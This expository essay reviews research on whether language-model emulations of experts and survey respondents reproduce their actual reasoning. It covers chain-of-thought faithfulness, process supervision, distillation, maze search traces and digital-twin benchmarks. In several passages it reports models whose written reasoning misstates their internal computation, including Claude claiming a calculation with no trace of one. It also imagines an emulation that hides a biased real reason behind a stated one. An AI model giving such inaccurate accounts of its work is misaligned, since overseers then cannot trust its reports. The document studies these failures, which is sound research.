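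Even if a model's text contains the steps that mattered, a reader still has to pick them out from dozens of others. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can do this, using the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for 15 school maths problems.

The researchers first tested which sentences in a model's reasoning influenced later ones. They removed one sentence, kept the others, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new version meant something different, the removed sentence had influenced it. Then they showed 80 people the reasoning up to a certain sentence and asked which one of four earlier sentences had influenced it.

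People chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Nobody got more than 48% of the 50 questions right, and neither a scientific education nor familiarity with such texts helped. Even on the half of the questions where at least 50% of people chose the same sentence, that sentence was right only about 40% of the time.

One question shows why the task is so hard. The problem says that James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model later writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice is the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model goes on to something else. An earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint is the more obvious choice, but removing it has no effect because the length is also in the problem.

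This makes the result a little less damning. The "hmm" sentence influenced what the model wrote next, but it isn't a reason to believe that a sprint is 60 metres. The method also misses facts that appear twice, since removing one copy leaves the other. Readers may be better at recognising the considerations that support the final answer than at predicting the next sentence. Still, they were confident enough to agree with each other and were mostly wrong, which is a good reason not to judge an emulation's operative reasons from its text alone.

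### Looking inside the model

A more direct approach is to compare what a model writes with the computation inside it. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers looked for patterns of activity in Claude 3.5 Haiku that correspond to recognisable concepts and traced how these patterns affect each other and the output.

Anthropic's researchers found that Claude added 36 and 59 using two parallel processes. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out its last digit. If the estimate is in the nineties and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. But when asked how it got 95, Claude described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

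The explanation is correct arithmetic, so an expert would give it full marks, and it matches how the expert would add. Comparing the stated reasons would therefore show perfect agreement, even though the steps that produced the two answers are quite different.

Claude's written steps sometimes match its internal computation. When it computed the square root of 0.64, researchers found that it represented the square root of 64 along the way, as its text implied. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one.

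The researchers could also test whether an intermediate step affected the answer. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude represented Texas internally before it answered "Austin". When they replaced the pattern for Texas with the one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This kind of test was missing for the orbit models.

At the time, the method captured only a fraction of the computation, even for short questions, and a person needed several hours to interpret the result for a few dozen words. A research proposal has thousands of words. For now, editing the proposal and checking whether the verdict changes is a much easier way to find out what an emulation responds to.

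### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

If a model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, an obvious remedy is to train it on the reasoning too. Uesato and colleagues compared training with and without this remedy on school maths. In one version, the model wrote many solutions to each problem and trained on those that reached the right answer, whatever their steps. In the other, it trained on complete solutions written by people.

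The two versions gave wrong answers about equally often, 23.5% of the time with answer-based training and 22.3% with step-based training. But human graders found mistakes in the reasoning behind 19.8% of the correct answers from the answer-based version, compared with only 11.4% from the step-based version. These rates are imprecise because the graders often disagreed about individual solutions. One solution from the answer-based version stated that "there are 2 days in a day" but still gave the correct number of face masks a man uses every two days.

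Written solutions take hundreds of times as much text as a final number. Someone who compared only the answers would have seen no reason to use written solutions, and would have been right if the number were all that mattered.

Answer-based training did much better when Uesato and colleagues added a second model, called a reward model, trained to predict whether a partial solution would lead to the right answer. Its training labels did not show whether the steps were correct. Its predictions still agreed with people's judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time, probably because recognising a sound step was easier than working out the final answer. When they used the reward model both to train the answer-based version and to choose among its solutions, the share of correct answers reached through mistaken reasoning fell to 5.5%.

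Uesato and colleagues warn that this may depend on the subject. In maths, wrong steps seldom lead to the right number, so checking the number nearly checks the steps. Checking a verdict on a proposal is a much weaker test of the reasoning, since a hopeless argument can easily end in the right choice between "accept" and "reject". OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* later found that a reward model trained on individual steps was much more reliable than one trained on answers, but also left open whether this holds outside maths.

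Better reasoning on familiar questions didn't bring better answers on new ones when Uesato and colleagues tried all their models on algebra problems from a different collection. Every model got between 60% and 70% of these problems wrong, with no clear difference between those trained on steps and those trained on answers. This was only one test, and the problems were very hard for the model, so it could have missed a small benefit.

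### Copying another model's reasoning

Engineers now often train small models on reasoning written by a larger one. This resembles training an emulation on an expert's written reasoning, except that the "expert" can produce any amount of it. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, looked at what the small models pick up. (The first Chinese phrase refers to someone who tried to copy the way people walked in Handan and forgot how to walk himself.)

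The larger model was DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason through trial and error, with rewards for correct answers. Across tasks such as arithmetic, syllogisms and everyday judgments about causes, the length of its reasoning correlated 0.64 with the time people needed. The correlation was 0.34 for six smaller models trained on its reasoning and 0.53 for comparable models without that training. Training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had therefore made the smaller models match human effort less closely.

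The copies wrote about as much as DeepSeek-R1 overall, but their lengths didn't match its lengths on individual problems. They seemed to have learned to write long reasoning, but not to recognize which problems need it. They used about 2.4 times as much text for each correct answer as the models without the training.

Hu and colleagues think the cause is that imitation treats every word alike. DeepSeek-R1 kept the long passages that led to right answers, while a model trained to imitate it is rewarded equally for reproducing "hmm, wait" and the step that solves the problem. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

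The copies averaged 90.0% accuracy on the tasks, compared with 85.7% for the models without the training, so they gained something from the reasoning even as they lost the match with human effort. Length is also a crude measure of reasoning. Two people can spend five minutes on a problem in entirely different ways, and a model could consider exactly what a person considers but use more words. Still, the study rules out the assumption that a model trained on good reasoning will learn to divide effort between problems the way the reasoning's author does. An emulation trained on the researcher's reviews might write three careful paragraphs about every proposal, including the ones she would dismiss in a line.

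### Reasoning about the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) went further and trained models on reasoning that had nothing to do with the question. The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. A standard search program called A* solves such mazes by exploring one square at a time, always continuing from the square with the lowest total of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining. Because A* follows exact rules, the researchers could check every step a model wrote.

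Researchers trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models saw each maze with the record of A*'s search and the correct path. Others saw the same mazes and paths, but with the search records swapped between mazes, so the "reasoning" described walls and squares that weren't there. The table gives the share of new mazes that each model solved.

| Training mazes | Reasoning in the training examples | Mazes of the same type | Unfamiliar cave-like mazes |
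|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | none | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Without loops | correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| With loops | correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| With loops | swapped | 89.1% | 95.4% |

Writing something before the answer helped a lot, even when it was irrelevant. The models trained on swapped records never wrote a valid search for the maze they were given, yet they solved more mazes in every row of the table. It is unclear why this works, but Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that consistency matters more than meaning, because swapping a small share of the records made a model worse, while swapping all of them didn't.

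Models trained on correct records usually wrote valid searches, but did so less often as the mazes got harder. On the longest mazes, about half of their correct paths came after an invalid search. Further training that rewarded only correct paths made this worse for the models trained on mazes with loops. On loop-free mazes, their accuracy rose from 41% to 64%, but the share of correct paths with a valid search fell from 89% to 52%.

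The test of validity was strict, since a single illegal step in a long search failed it. The models were also tiny and trained only on mazes, although Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results after training an existing language model with 8 billion parameters. The experiment is strong evidence that a model can give better answers after training on reasoning without having learned to reason that way. If an engineer adds the researcher's written reasons to an emulation's training and its verdicts then match the researcher's more often, the content of those reasons may have played no part in the improvement.

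### What an expert's written reasons would add

The content of an expert's reasoning can be useful, despite the maze results. A maze contains everything a model needs to find a path, and any legal path to the goal is correct. But the researcher's past verdicts may not show whether she goes by controls or by statisticians. One sentence of her reasoning, such as "I rejected this because nothing was compared with the treatment", could show which she uses.

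An experiment by Anthropic shows that reading the reasons behind a set of preferences can change what a model does on new questions. The researchers trained two models on the same preferences about cheese. Before this training, one model had read documents that attributed the preferences to a belief in affordability, and the other had read documents that attributed them to a fondness for American things. Each model then generalised towards the value it had read about.

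Training documents apparently have to present a behaviour explicitly as a consequence of a value. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those*, including both in the training data wasn't enough. Documents that explained the values behind rules also worked better than bare lists of rules, which fits what happened with MYCIN and tetracycline. In related work on teaching Claude to behave well, Anthropic found that demonstrations alone often fell short, and that teaching the model to explain why some actions are better than others helped more.

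The researcher's accept and reject letters would therefore be more useful for an emulation if each included a line tying the verdict to a particular feature of the proposal. General remarks about the importance of rigour would probably add little, even if she made them in every letter.

Training on her stated reasons would also introduce the errors in them. Experts' reports of their own cues are only partly accurate, and letters to applicants are written to be polite. Suppose she rejects a rival laboratory's proposals, always citing their small samples, but accepts equally small samples from everyone else. An emulation trained only on her reasons might apply the sample-size rule to everybody. It would match fewer of her verdicts but be fairer than she is. An emulation trained on both her verdicts and her reasons could learn the whole pattern, rejecting the rival laboratory's proposals and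 citing their small samples. It would then share her verdicts, her stated reason and her real reason, without mentioning the rivalry in its text.

The maze experiment suggests a good way to test how much her reasons contribute. An engineer could train one emulation on her verdicts alone, a second on her verdicts with her reasons, and a third on her verdicts with the reasons shuffled between proposals. All three might match her equally well on familiar proposals, so the engineer would then give them and her a few dozen diagnostic cases. If the second emulation agrees with her on these and the third doesn't, the second has learned something from her reasons.

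## Language models made to answer as particular people

Engineers have used language models to emulate hundreds of scientists and thousands of survey respondents. How good these emulations look depends heavily on what they are compared with, because a capable model given no information about a person can still guess much of what that person would say.

### Researchers on topics they had not yet reached

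Gu and colleagues ran the most direct test, using the papers of 217 AI researchers. They sorted each researcher's first-author papers by topic, kept the most recent topic for the test, and let the models read only papers on earlier topics. The test papers were typically about two years newer. Their questions are new to the emulation, but the researcher later worked on them, so the emulation's reasoning can be compared with the researcher's.

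Annotators copied four passages from each paper's introduction, covering the background, motivation, approach and solution. A model had to write this reasoning itself, as the researcher would. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then scored the model's reasoning from 1 to 5 on five dimensions: premises, strategic preferences, logical patterns, vocabulary and avoidance of approaches the researcher has criticised. For example, if a researcher objects to collecting data and training on it without a theory, a model that proposes this should get a low score for avoidance.

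The main tests used the 100 researchers whose papers people had annotated by hand. Each model wrote its reasoning under five conditions that differed in what it could read first. The table gives the average of the five scores.

| What the model could read | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the researcher | 4.18 | 3.81 | 3.52 | 3.09 |
| Another researcher's papers, picked at random | 4.10 | 3.63 | 3.36 | 2.88 |
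| The researcher's papers on earlier topics | 4.22 | 3.81 | 3.56 | 3.12 |
| The researcher's other papers on the latest topic | 4.40 | 4.02 | 4.03 | 3.58 |
| The researcher's actual reasoning (in effect, the answer) | 4.50 | 4.17 | 4.17 | 3.71 |

All four models scored higher with the researcher's own earlier papers than with a stranger's. Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that models can imitate an individual's behaviour, though not yet the thinking behind it. The first row suggests that even this claim is too strong. GPT-5.1 gained about 0.05 points from the researcher's papers and lost about 0.08 from the stranger's. Gemini 2.5 gained nothing from the researcher's papers. In every model, most of the gap between the two conditions came from the stranger's papers lowering the score.

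GPT-5-nano also rated how close each text was in meaning to what the researcher had written. All four models scored slightly worse on that rating when given the researcher's earlier papers than when given none.

Another problem is that the judge, GPT-5-nano, probably gave high scores to clear and sensible reasoning whether or not it resembled the researcher's. GPT-5.1 scored 4.18 with no information about the researcher, while Llama 3.1 8B scored only 3.71 when given the answer. A good measure of likeness to one person should have ranked Llama higher. Comparisons within one model are safer than comparisons between models, but they leave a narrow range in which to detect a difference. GPT-5.1 scored only about a third of a point higher with the answer than with no information.

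Three senior PhD students graded some of the outputs by hand, 100 for each condition. The table gives their grades in per cent.

| Grade | GPT-5.1, earlier topics | GPT-5.1, latest topic | Qwen3-235B, earlier topics | Qwen3-235B, latest topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the researcher's thinking | 9 | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Simple imitation of past work | 51 | 26 | 58 | 35 |
| Attempted the researcher's way of thinking, but failed | 38 | 67 | 31 | 60 |
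| Transferred the researcher's way of thinking | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

When GPT-5.1 was given only a researcher's earlier topics, it imitated past work in 51% of cases and carried over the researcher's way of thinking in 2%. Gu and colleagues illustrate the usual failure with a researcher who avoids shallow shortcuts and starts each project by modelling its objective. The model interpreted the new task correctly but then reused specific methods from the researcher's old papers.

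The students agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.43), so the difference between 2% and 4% is not meaningful, and a stricter or more lenient grader could have changed both figures. Grading differences are less likely to explain why half of the outputs reused old methods. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may do better. But up to GPT-5.1, more capable models scored higher in every condition without clearly benefiting more from the researcher's earlier papers.

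### More of the researcher's words, less of the reasoning

Gu and colleagues also tried to improve the two small models. Training a separate copy for each researcher barely changed the reasoning scores. Training one copy on all the researchers together, with a profile to identify each, raised scores on a standard measure of word overlap with the researcher's text, from 22.1 to 28.0 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 23.1 to 27.2 for Qwen3-8B. But it lowered their average reasoning scores, from 3.09 to 2.98 and from 3.52 to 2.87 respectively, so choosing between versions by word overlap would have meant choosing the one that reasoned less like the researchers.

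Gu and colleagues suggest that training on many people at once averages away what is distinctive about each. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in an earlier test on ordinary people. Further training captured a person's everyday chat style better, while systems that consulted a record of the person did better on opinions and preferences.

A prompt that explained psychological theories of how people solve problems worked better than training. With it, Qwen3-8B averaged 3.97, compared with 3.56 when given only the researcher's earlier papers. The prompt may just have improved the model's reasoning in general, which the judge seems to score highly. Repeating the test with a different researcher's papers would help test this explanation.

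### What an introduction leaves out

Even a perfect score on this benchmark would mean only that a model's reasoning matches the reasoning in the researcher's introductions. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, point out that a paper presents the final idea and omits the failed attempts and most of the reasoning between versions. They traced eight projects using the project authors' own explanations of each step.

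Researchers in one project wanted a model to describe tables in words after seeing only a few hundred examples. They noticed that a model can learn to copy entries from a table with so few examples, but can't learn to write fluently. They then realised that an existing network already switched between a part that writes and a part that copies, so they could replace the writing part with a language model that already wrote well and keep everything else. An emulation given only the fact that the researchers had combined two components would lack the reason the components fitted together, which it would need to judge the next combination.

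Li and Chen recommend recording such steps while a project is running, because researchers may not remember their reasons accurately afterwards. For someone who wants to emulate a living researcher, such a record is probably more useful than another hundred of her papers.

### Guessing a scientist's next paper

*MirrorMind* (2025) reports what looks like a better result. Its system builds a memory of each scientist from their publications, and the designers tested it on 200 scientists from many fields. Half the questions asked whether the scientist had worked on a given subject. The other half, meant to test the scientist's style of thinking, supplied some recent papers and asked which of ten summaries described the next one. The system chose the right summary 49% of the time with one language model and 52% with another. Without the memory, the same models scored 37% and 42%, and guessing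 would give 10%.

A system could pass both tests without knowing how the scientist thinks. It can answer the first kind of question by looking through a list of publications. Scientists tend to stay with a subject for several papers, so it should often answer the second kind correctly by choosing the summary closest in subject to the recent papers. The scores without a memory suggest that this accounts for much of the success. A test that offered ten papers taking different approaches to the same subject would be more informative.

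### Model judges and simulated patients

GPT-5-nano's scores would be less worrying if language models judged likeness reliably, but the evidence from simulated patients is mixed. Trainee therapists can practise on a language model that plays a patient, and developers often have a second model rate how faithfully the first plays its part. *PSI-Bench* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which a judging model's fidelity scores and experts' ratings showed opposite trends, so a developer who followed the model's scores would have moved away from what the experts considered faithful.

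Newer models aren't always better judges. In *PatientAct* (2026), GPT-5.4 ranked several simulated patients differently from human raters. On one criterion, it gave a patient called Patient-ψ 4.60 out of 5, while people gave it 3.65, though the two scores were almost equal on another. The patients ran on an older OpenAI model, so GPT-5.4 may have favoured a familiar style. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) found clear favouritism of this kind when models and medical specialists compared AI systems' answers. GPT-5.5 strongly preferred its own, and its rankings correlated −0.20 with the specialists', compared with 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8.

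*When Should a Virtual Patient Ask?* (2026) had four current models and a group of nursing experts rate how well 40 simulated patients sought information. The models' overall ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.63 to 0.79 and differed from them by less than a point on a five-point scale. So a model can be a decent judge, but someone has to check its ratings against experts' ratings on the task in question. For the benchmark of AI researchers, the students' grades are better evidence than GPT-5-nano's scores.

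### Copies of survey respondents

Surveys can test a copy without a judge, because the person and the copy answer the same multiple-choice questions and anyone can see whether their answers match. The best-known public collection, Twin-2K-500, contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Researchers put one person's answers into a language model's prompt to make what they call a *digital twin*. On questions held back from the prompt, the first twins were 71.7% accurate on average. When the people answered again later, they matched their own earlier answers 81.7% of the time, so the twins' accuracy was about 88% of the people's own consistency.

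This is less impressive when compared with how well a model does without knowing the person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics ranging from privacy to politics, and asked their twins the same questions. They measured accuracy as one minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, with the gap expressed as a fraction of the scale's range. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83.

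| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, without a model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving a model hundreds of a person's own answers raised its accuracy by 0.014 over a model given no information about the person, but did not raise it significantly over a model given only demographic facts. As measured by correlation, the answers did make the twins slightly better at distinguishing between people.

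Accuracy and correlation measure different things, so one can change without the other. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar backgrounds who answer 2 and 4. A twin based on demographics answers 3 for both. Twins given more information about each person might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is still off by one point, so accuracy is the same, but the second pair of twins correctly shows which person gave the higher answer.

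Studies also differ in how they compute the correlation. Peng and colleagues checked, for each outcome, whether people who scored high had twins that scored high. An earlier study of twins built from interviews reported much higher correlations, but it compared each person's answers with their twin's across questions. A twin can do well on that measure by giving the answers almost everyone gives, such as rating honesty above theft.

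The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own answers. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best version reached a correlation of only 0.23.

People tend to stick with whichever option someone has preselected for them. In one study, a language model made to answer as particular people showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. The model was probably reproducing the classic experiment's published result from its training data rather than predicting how anyone would behave.

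### What to compare an emulation with

Suppose an emulation agrees with the funding body's researcher on 84% of proposals. Whether that is good depends on how often she would agree with

- a typical reviewer in her field, for example the majority verdict of her colleagues
- the same language model, asked for its own verdict without any of her papers or past decisions
- herself, judging the same proposals again a few weeks later

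Suppose a model emulating a researcher matches her answers 84% of the time, a typical reviewer does so 82% of the time, the plain model 80%, and the researcher herself 90% when she answers again. The emulation is then a quarter of the way from the typical reviewer's score to her own. It would be true to report that the emulation reaches 93% of her own consistency, but the typical reviewer would score 91% on the same measure.

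An emulation of an expert can match her verdicts more often than she matches them herself. If she gives her usual verdict 95% of the time and lapses at random on the rest, her verdicts on two occasions will match about 90% of the time. An emulation that always gave her usual verdict would match her 95% of the time. Formulas fitted to clinicians' judgments could be more accurate than the clinicians for much the same reason.

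Another useful comparison would be with a person who knows the expert well. *Who are you?* compares machine impersonators with the target's own friends. For a researcher, a long-standing collaborator could serve as that person.

Twins built with personal information sometimes do much better than these baselines. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of about a thousand people in which twins built from interviews and surveys matched people's answers to a social survey 86% as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again. Twins built only from demographics reached 74%. This gap is much larger than the one Peng and colleagues found, possibly because the interviews covered topics closer to those in the survey.

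### People who are far from average

A language model answering as a particular person can have a low average error without capturing what distinguishes that person from others. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person. For openness to experience, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a large population sample, so the posts seem to have helped.

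But GPT-4's error was only 0.58 without the posts, and two small models that also hadn't read any posts did better, at 0.47. Most people in the sample scored high on openness, so a model that assumes everyone is fairly open will usually be close. GPT-4's error was much larger for less open people, rising from about 0.2 for the most open quarter to 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter.

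Random scores are also an easy baseline to beat. If scores follow a normal distribution, always guessing the population's average produces about 30% less error than drawing a score at random, though neither method uses any information about the person.

Di Cursi and colleagues tested fairly old models, and Facebook posts may contain little information about some traits. But the same tendency appears in *The Average Patient* (2026), which compares simulated psychiatric patients with real people. The models' answers to each question clustered around the severity the prompt implied. A real patient with moderate depression might sleep terribly but eat normally, and a therapist who had practised only on simulated patients whose symptoms were all moderate could be unprepared for that.

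This matters for emulating an expert because people seldom want a copy of someone whose judgement is typical. If the researcher is unusually strict about controls but otherwise ordinary, an emulation could match her on nearly every proposal by answering as an ordinary reviewer would. It would then fail on the very proposals people would want her opinion on. Evaluations should therefore count errors separately for cases where she disagrees with her colleagues.

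### Average effects without individual differences

Twins, which are language models made to answer as particular people, can reproduce the result of an experiment while revealing little or nothing about how the people in it differ. Wang and colleagues compared the Twin-2K-500 participants with their twins in 12 experiments, one of which tested whether people choose differently when the same outcomes are worded as gains or as losses. The wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94, which is a fair match. But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003, so the twins' answers were no help in predicting who would answer above or below the average.

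The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. The highest was 0.26, in an experiment where the twins got the direction of the average effect wrong.

These twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, so Wang and colleagues also tried newer models. They tested them on how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, a question that should have been easier because a person's party bears directly on the answer. Moving from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.4 roughly halved the error in the group averages, but raised the average individual correlation only from 0.19 to 0.22. That improvement might satisfy someone who wants to know what voters think on average, but emulating a single researcher requires getting that person's individual judgements right.

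The twins are also too well informed. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested several more recent models on the same data. When people guess how many countries there are in Africa, they tend to shift their estimates towards a high or low number they have just seen, but three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, at least 93% of the time. In a scenario about vaccination, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but in five of the models no more than 9.4% of twins did. In a sign of progress, DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 known effects, while most of the models reproduced between five and seven.

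### Answering as a weaker model

A model may struggle to copy anyone who makes mistakes it wouldn't make. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) cites earlier research that found models cannot play personas who perform worse than the models do. In July 2026, an independent researcher spent a day testing a version of this by asking strong models to answer as earlier models would.

GPT-4o chose a wrong answer to 105 multiple-choice maths questions. GPT-5.4, answering normally, chose the same wrong answer to 24 of them. When prompted to think first about the errors GPT-4o was likely to make, it matched 52. Picking a wrong option at random every time would have matched about 35, since each question had three, so GPT-5.4 could evidently identify which mistakes were tempting.

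GPT-5.4 seems to have been imitating a weaker model in general rather than GPT-4o in particular. When the experimenter changed only the name of the model to imitate, GPT-5.4 kept the same answer on 93% of the questions where the two named models had given different answers. A Claude Opus model, which also seems to have been imitating a weaker model in general, kept the same answer on 97%.

Shared errors are usually good evidence of shared reasoning, but they are weaker evidence when the prompt asks for errors, because the model imitating GPT-4o may just be making the mistakes that any weaker model would make. The experiment also concentrated on questions that GPT-4o got wrong. A model prompted to make errors may give wrong answers to questions that GPT-4o got right, so overall agreement could fall even as shared errors rise.

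An engineer could easily test any emulation of a researcher by swapping the researcher's record for a colleague's and comparing the verdicts only on proposals where the two are known to disagree. If the verdicts stay the same, the emulation is answering as a generic reviewer.

### Telling the model which answers matter

The most encouraging results come from selecting relevant personal information rather than adding more. When Zhang and Ma had language models fill in a personality questionnaire as particular people, giving the models each person's answers to the most relevant earlier questions worked nearly as well as giving them the complete record, and much better than demographics.

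Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, went further and had a system work out which answers matter for a decision, and how. The decision was whether to buy a product, such as a box of juice pouches for $9.43. A language model read the questions and proposed traits that might affect the answers. The system then looked for evidence of each trait in people's other survey answers and kept only the traits whose evidence improved its predictions.

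Two of the six traits remained, restraint in spending and a liking for unusual brands. They were based on only seven survey questions. The system also learned when to use these traits. For instance, it uses a liking for unusual brands only if the product is clearly mainstream or clearly distinctive.

Deng and colleagues developed these rules on 20 people and 20 products and tested them on 30 other people and 20 other products. The participants had answered the purchase questions twice. With the whole survey in its prompt, the small model GPT-5.4 nano matched 57.3% of their first answers and 55.8% of their second. With the two traits and the rules, it matched 62.3% and 62.6%. No other model they tried with the whole survey, including the larger GPT-5.4, did significantly better than nano did with the traits and rules.

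The copies still have a long way to go, since people matched their own answers 85% of the time and a coin would match 50%. The questions about new products were also the same kind as those about the old ones. Some of the improvement may come from better general rules about shopping, which could be tested by swapping the evidence between people. Still, stating the considerations explicitly helped a copy with people and products it hadn't seen. Deng and colleagues say that the rules describe how the copy uses the evidence, and that people may decide in some other way, as with Hoffman's formulas.

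### Reasons borrowed from the product

Few studies of digital twins check the reasons as well as the answers. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (Pandey and Jajoo, 2026) reports a small study for the company Kairosity that checked both. In it, 94 Indian women read descriptions of three sunscreens and said how likely they were to buy each one, and why. Language models then sorted the explanations into seven kinds of reason, such as price, trust in the evidence, and how the product feels on the skin, and marked each reason as counting for or against buying.

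Adding a woman's coded reasons to her background, her sunscreen habits and the product description substantially improved predictions of how likely she was to buy the product. Some of that improvement is unsurprising, because the women explained their ratings after giving them, and people try to make their explanations fit their ratings.

Pandey and Jajoo then had language models supply a woman's reasons without seeing her explanation or rating. The simulated reasons sounded plausible but often repeated the product's selling points. One sunscreen, for example, was a prestige Korean product priced at 1,299 rupees. Its Korean origin counted as a reason only if the respondent used it as one, and she might care much more about the price. A simulated respondent can correctly predict that someone won't buy a sunscreen without helping a company decide whether to lower the price or change the texture.

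Pandey and Jajoo test whether simulated reasons are useful by comparing them with no reasons and with real reasons shuffled between people. Shuffling preserves how often each reason appears but assigns the reasons to the wrong people, so the comparison shows whether a simulator has learned only what buyers in general tend to mention.

An emulation of the researcher could likewise cite whatever strengths the applicants claim. An engineer could test for this by adding praise for the design's rigour to a proposal's summary, without changing the design. If the emulation then cites rigour as a new reason for accepting the proposal, it is repeating the applicants' reasons rather than hers.
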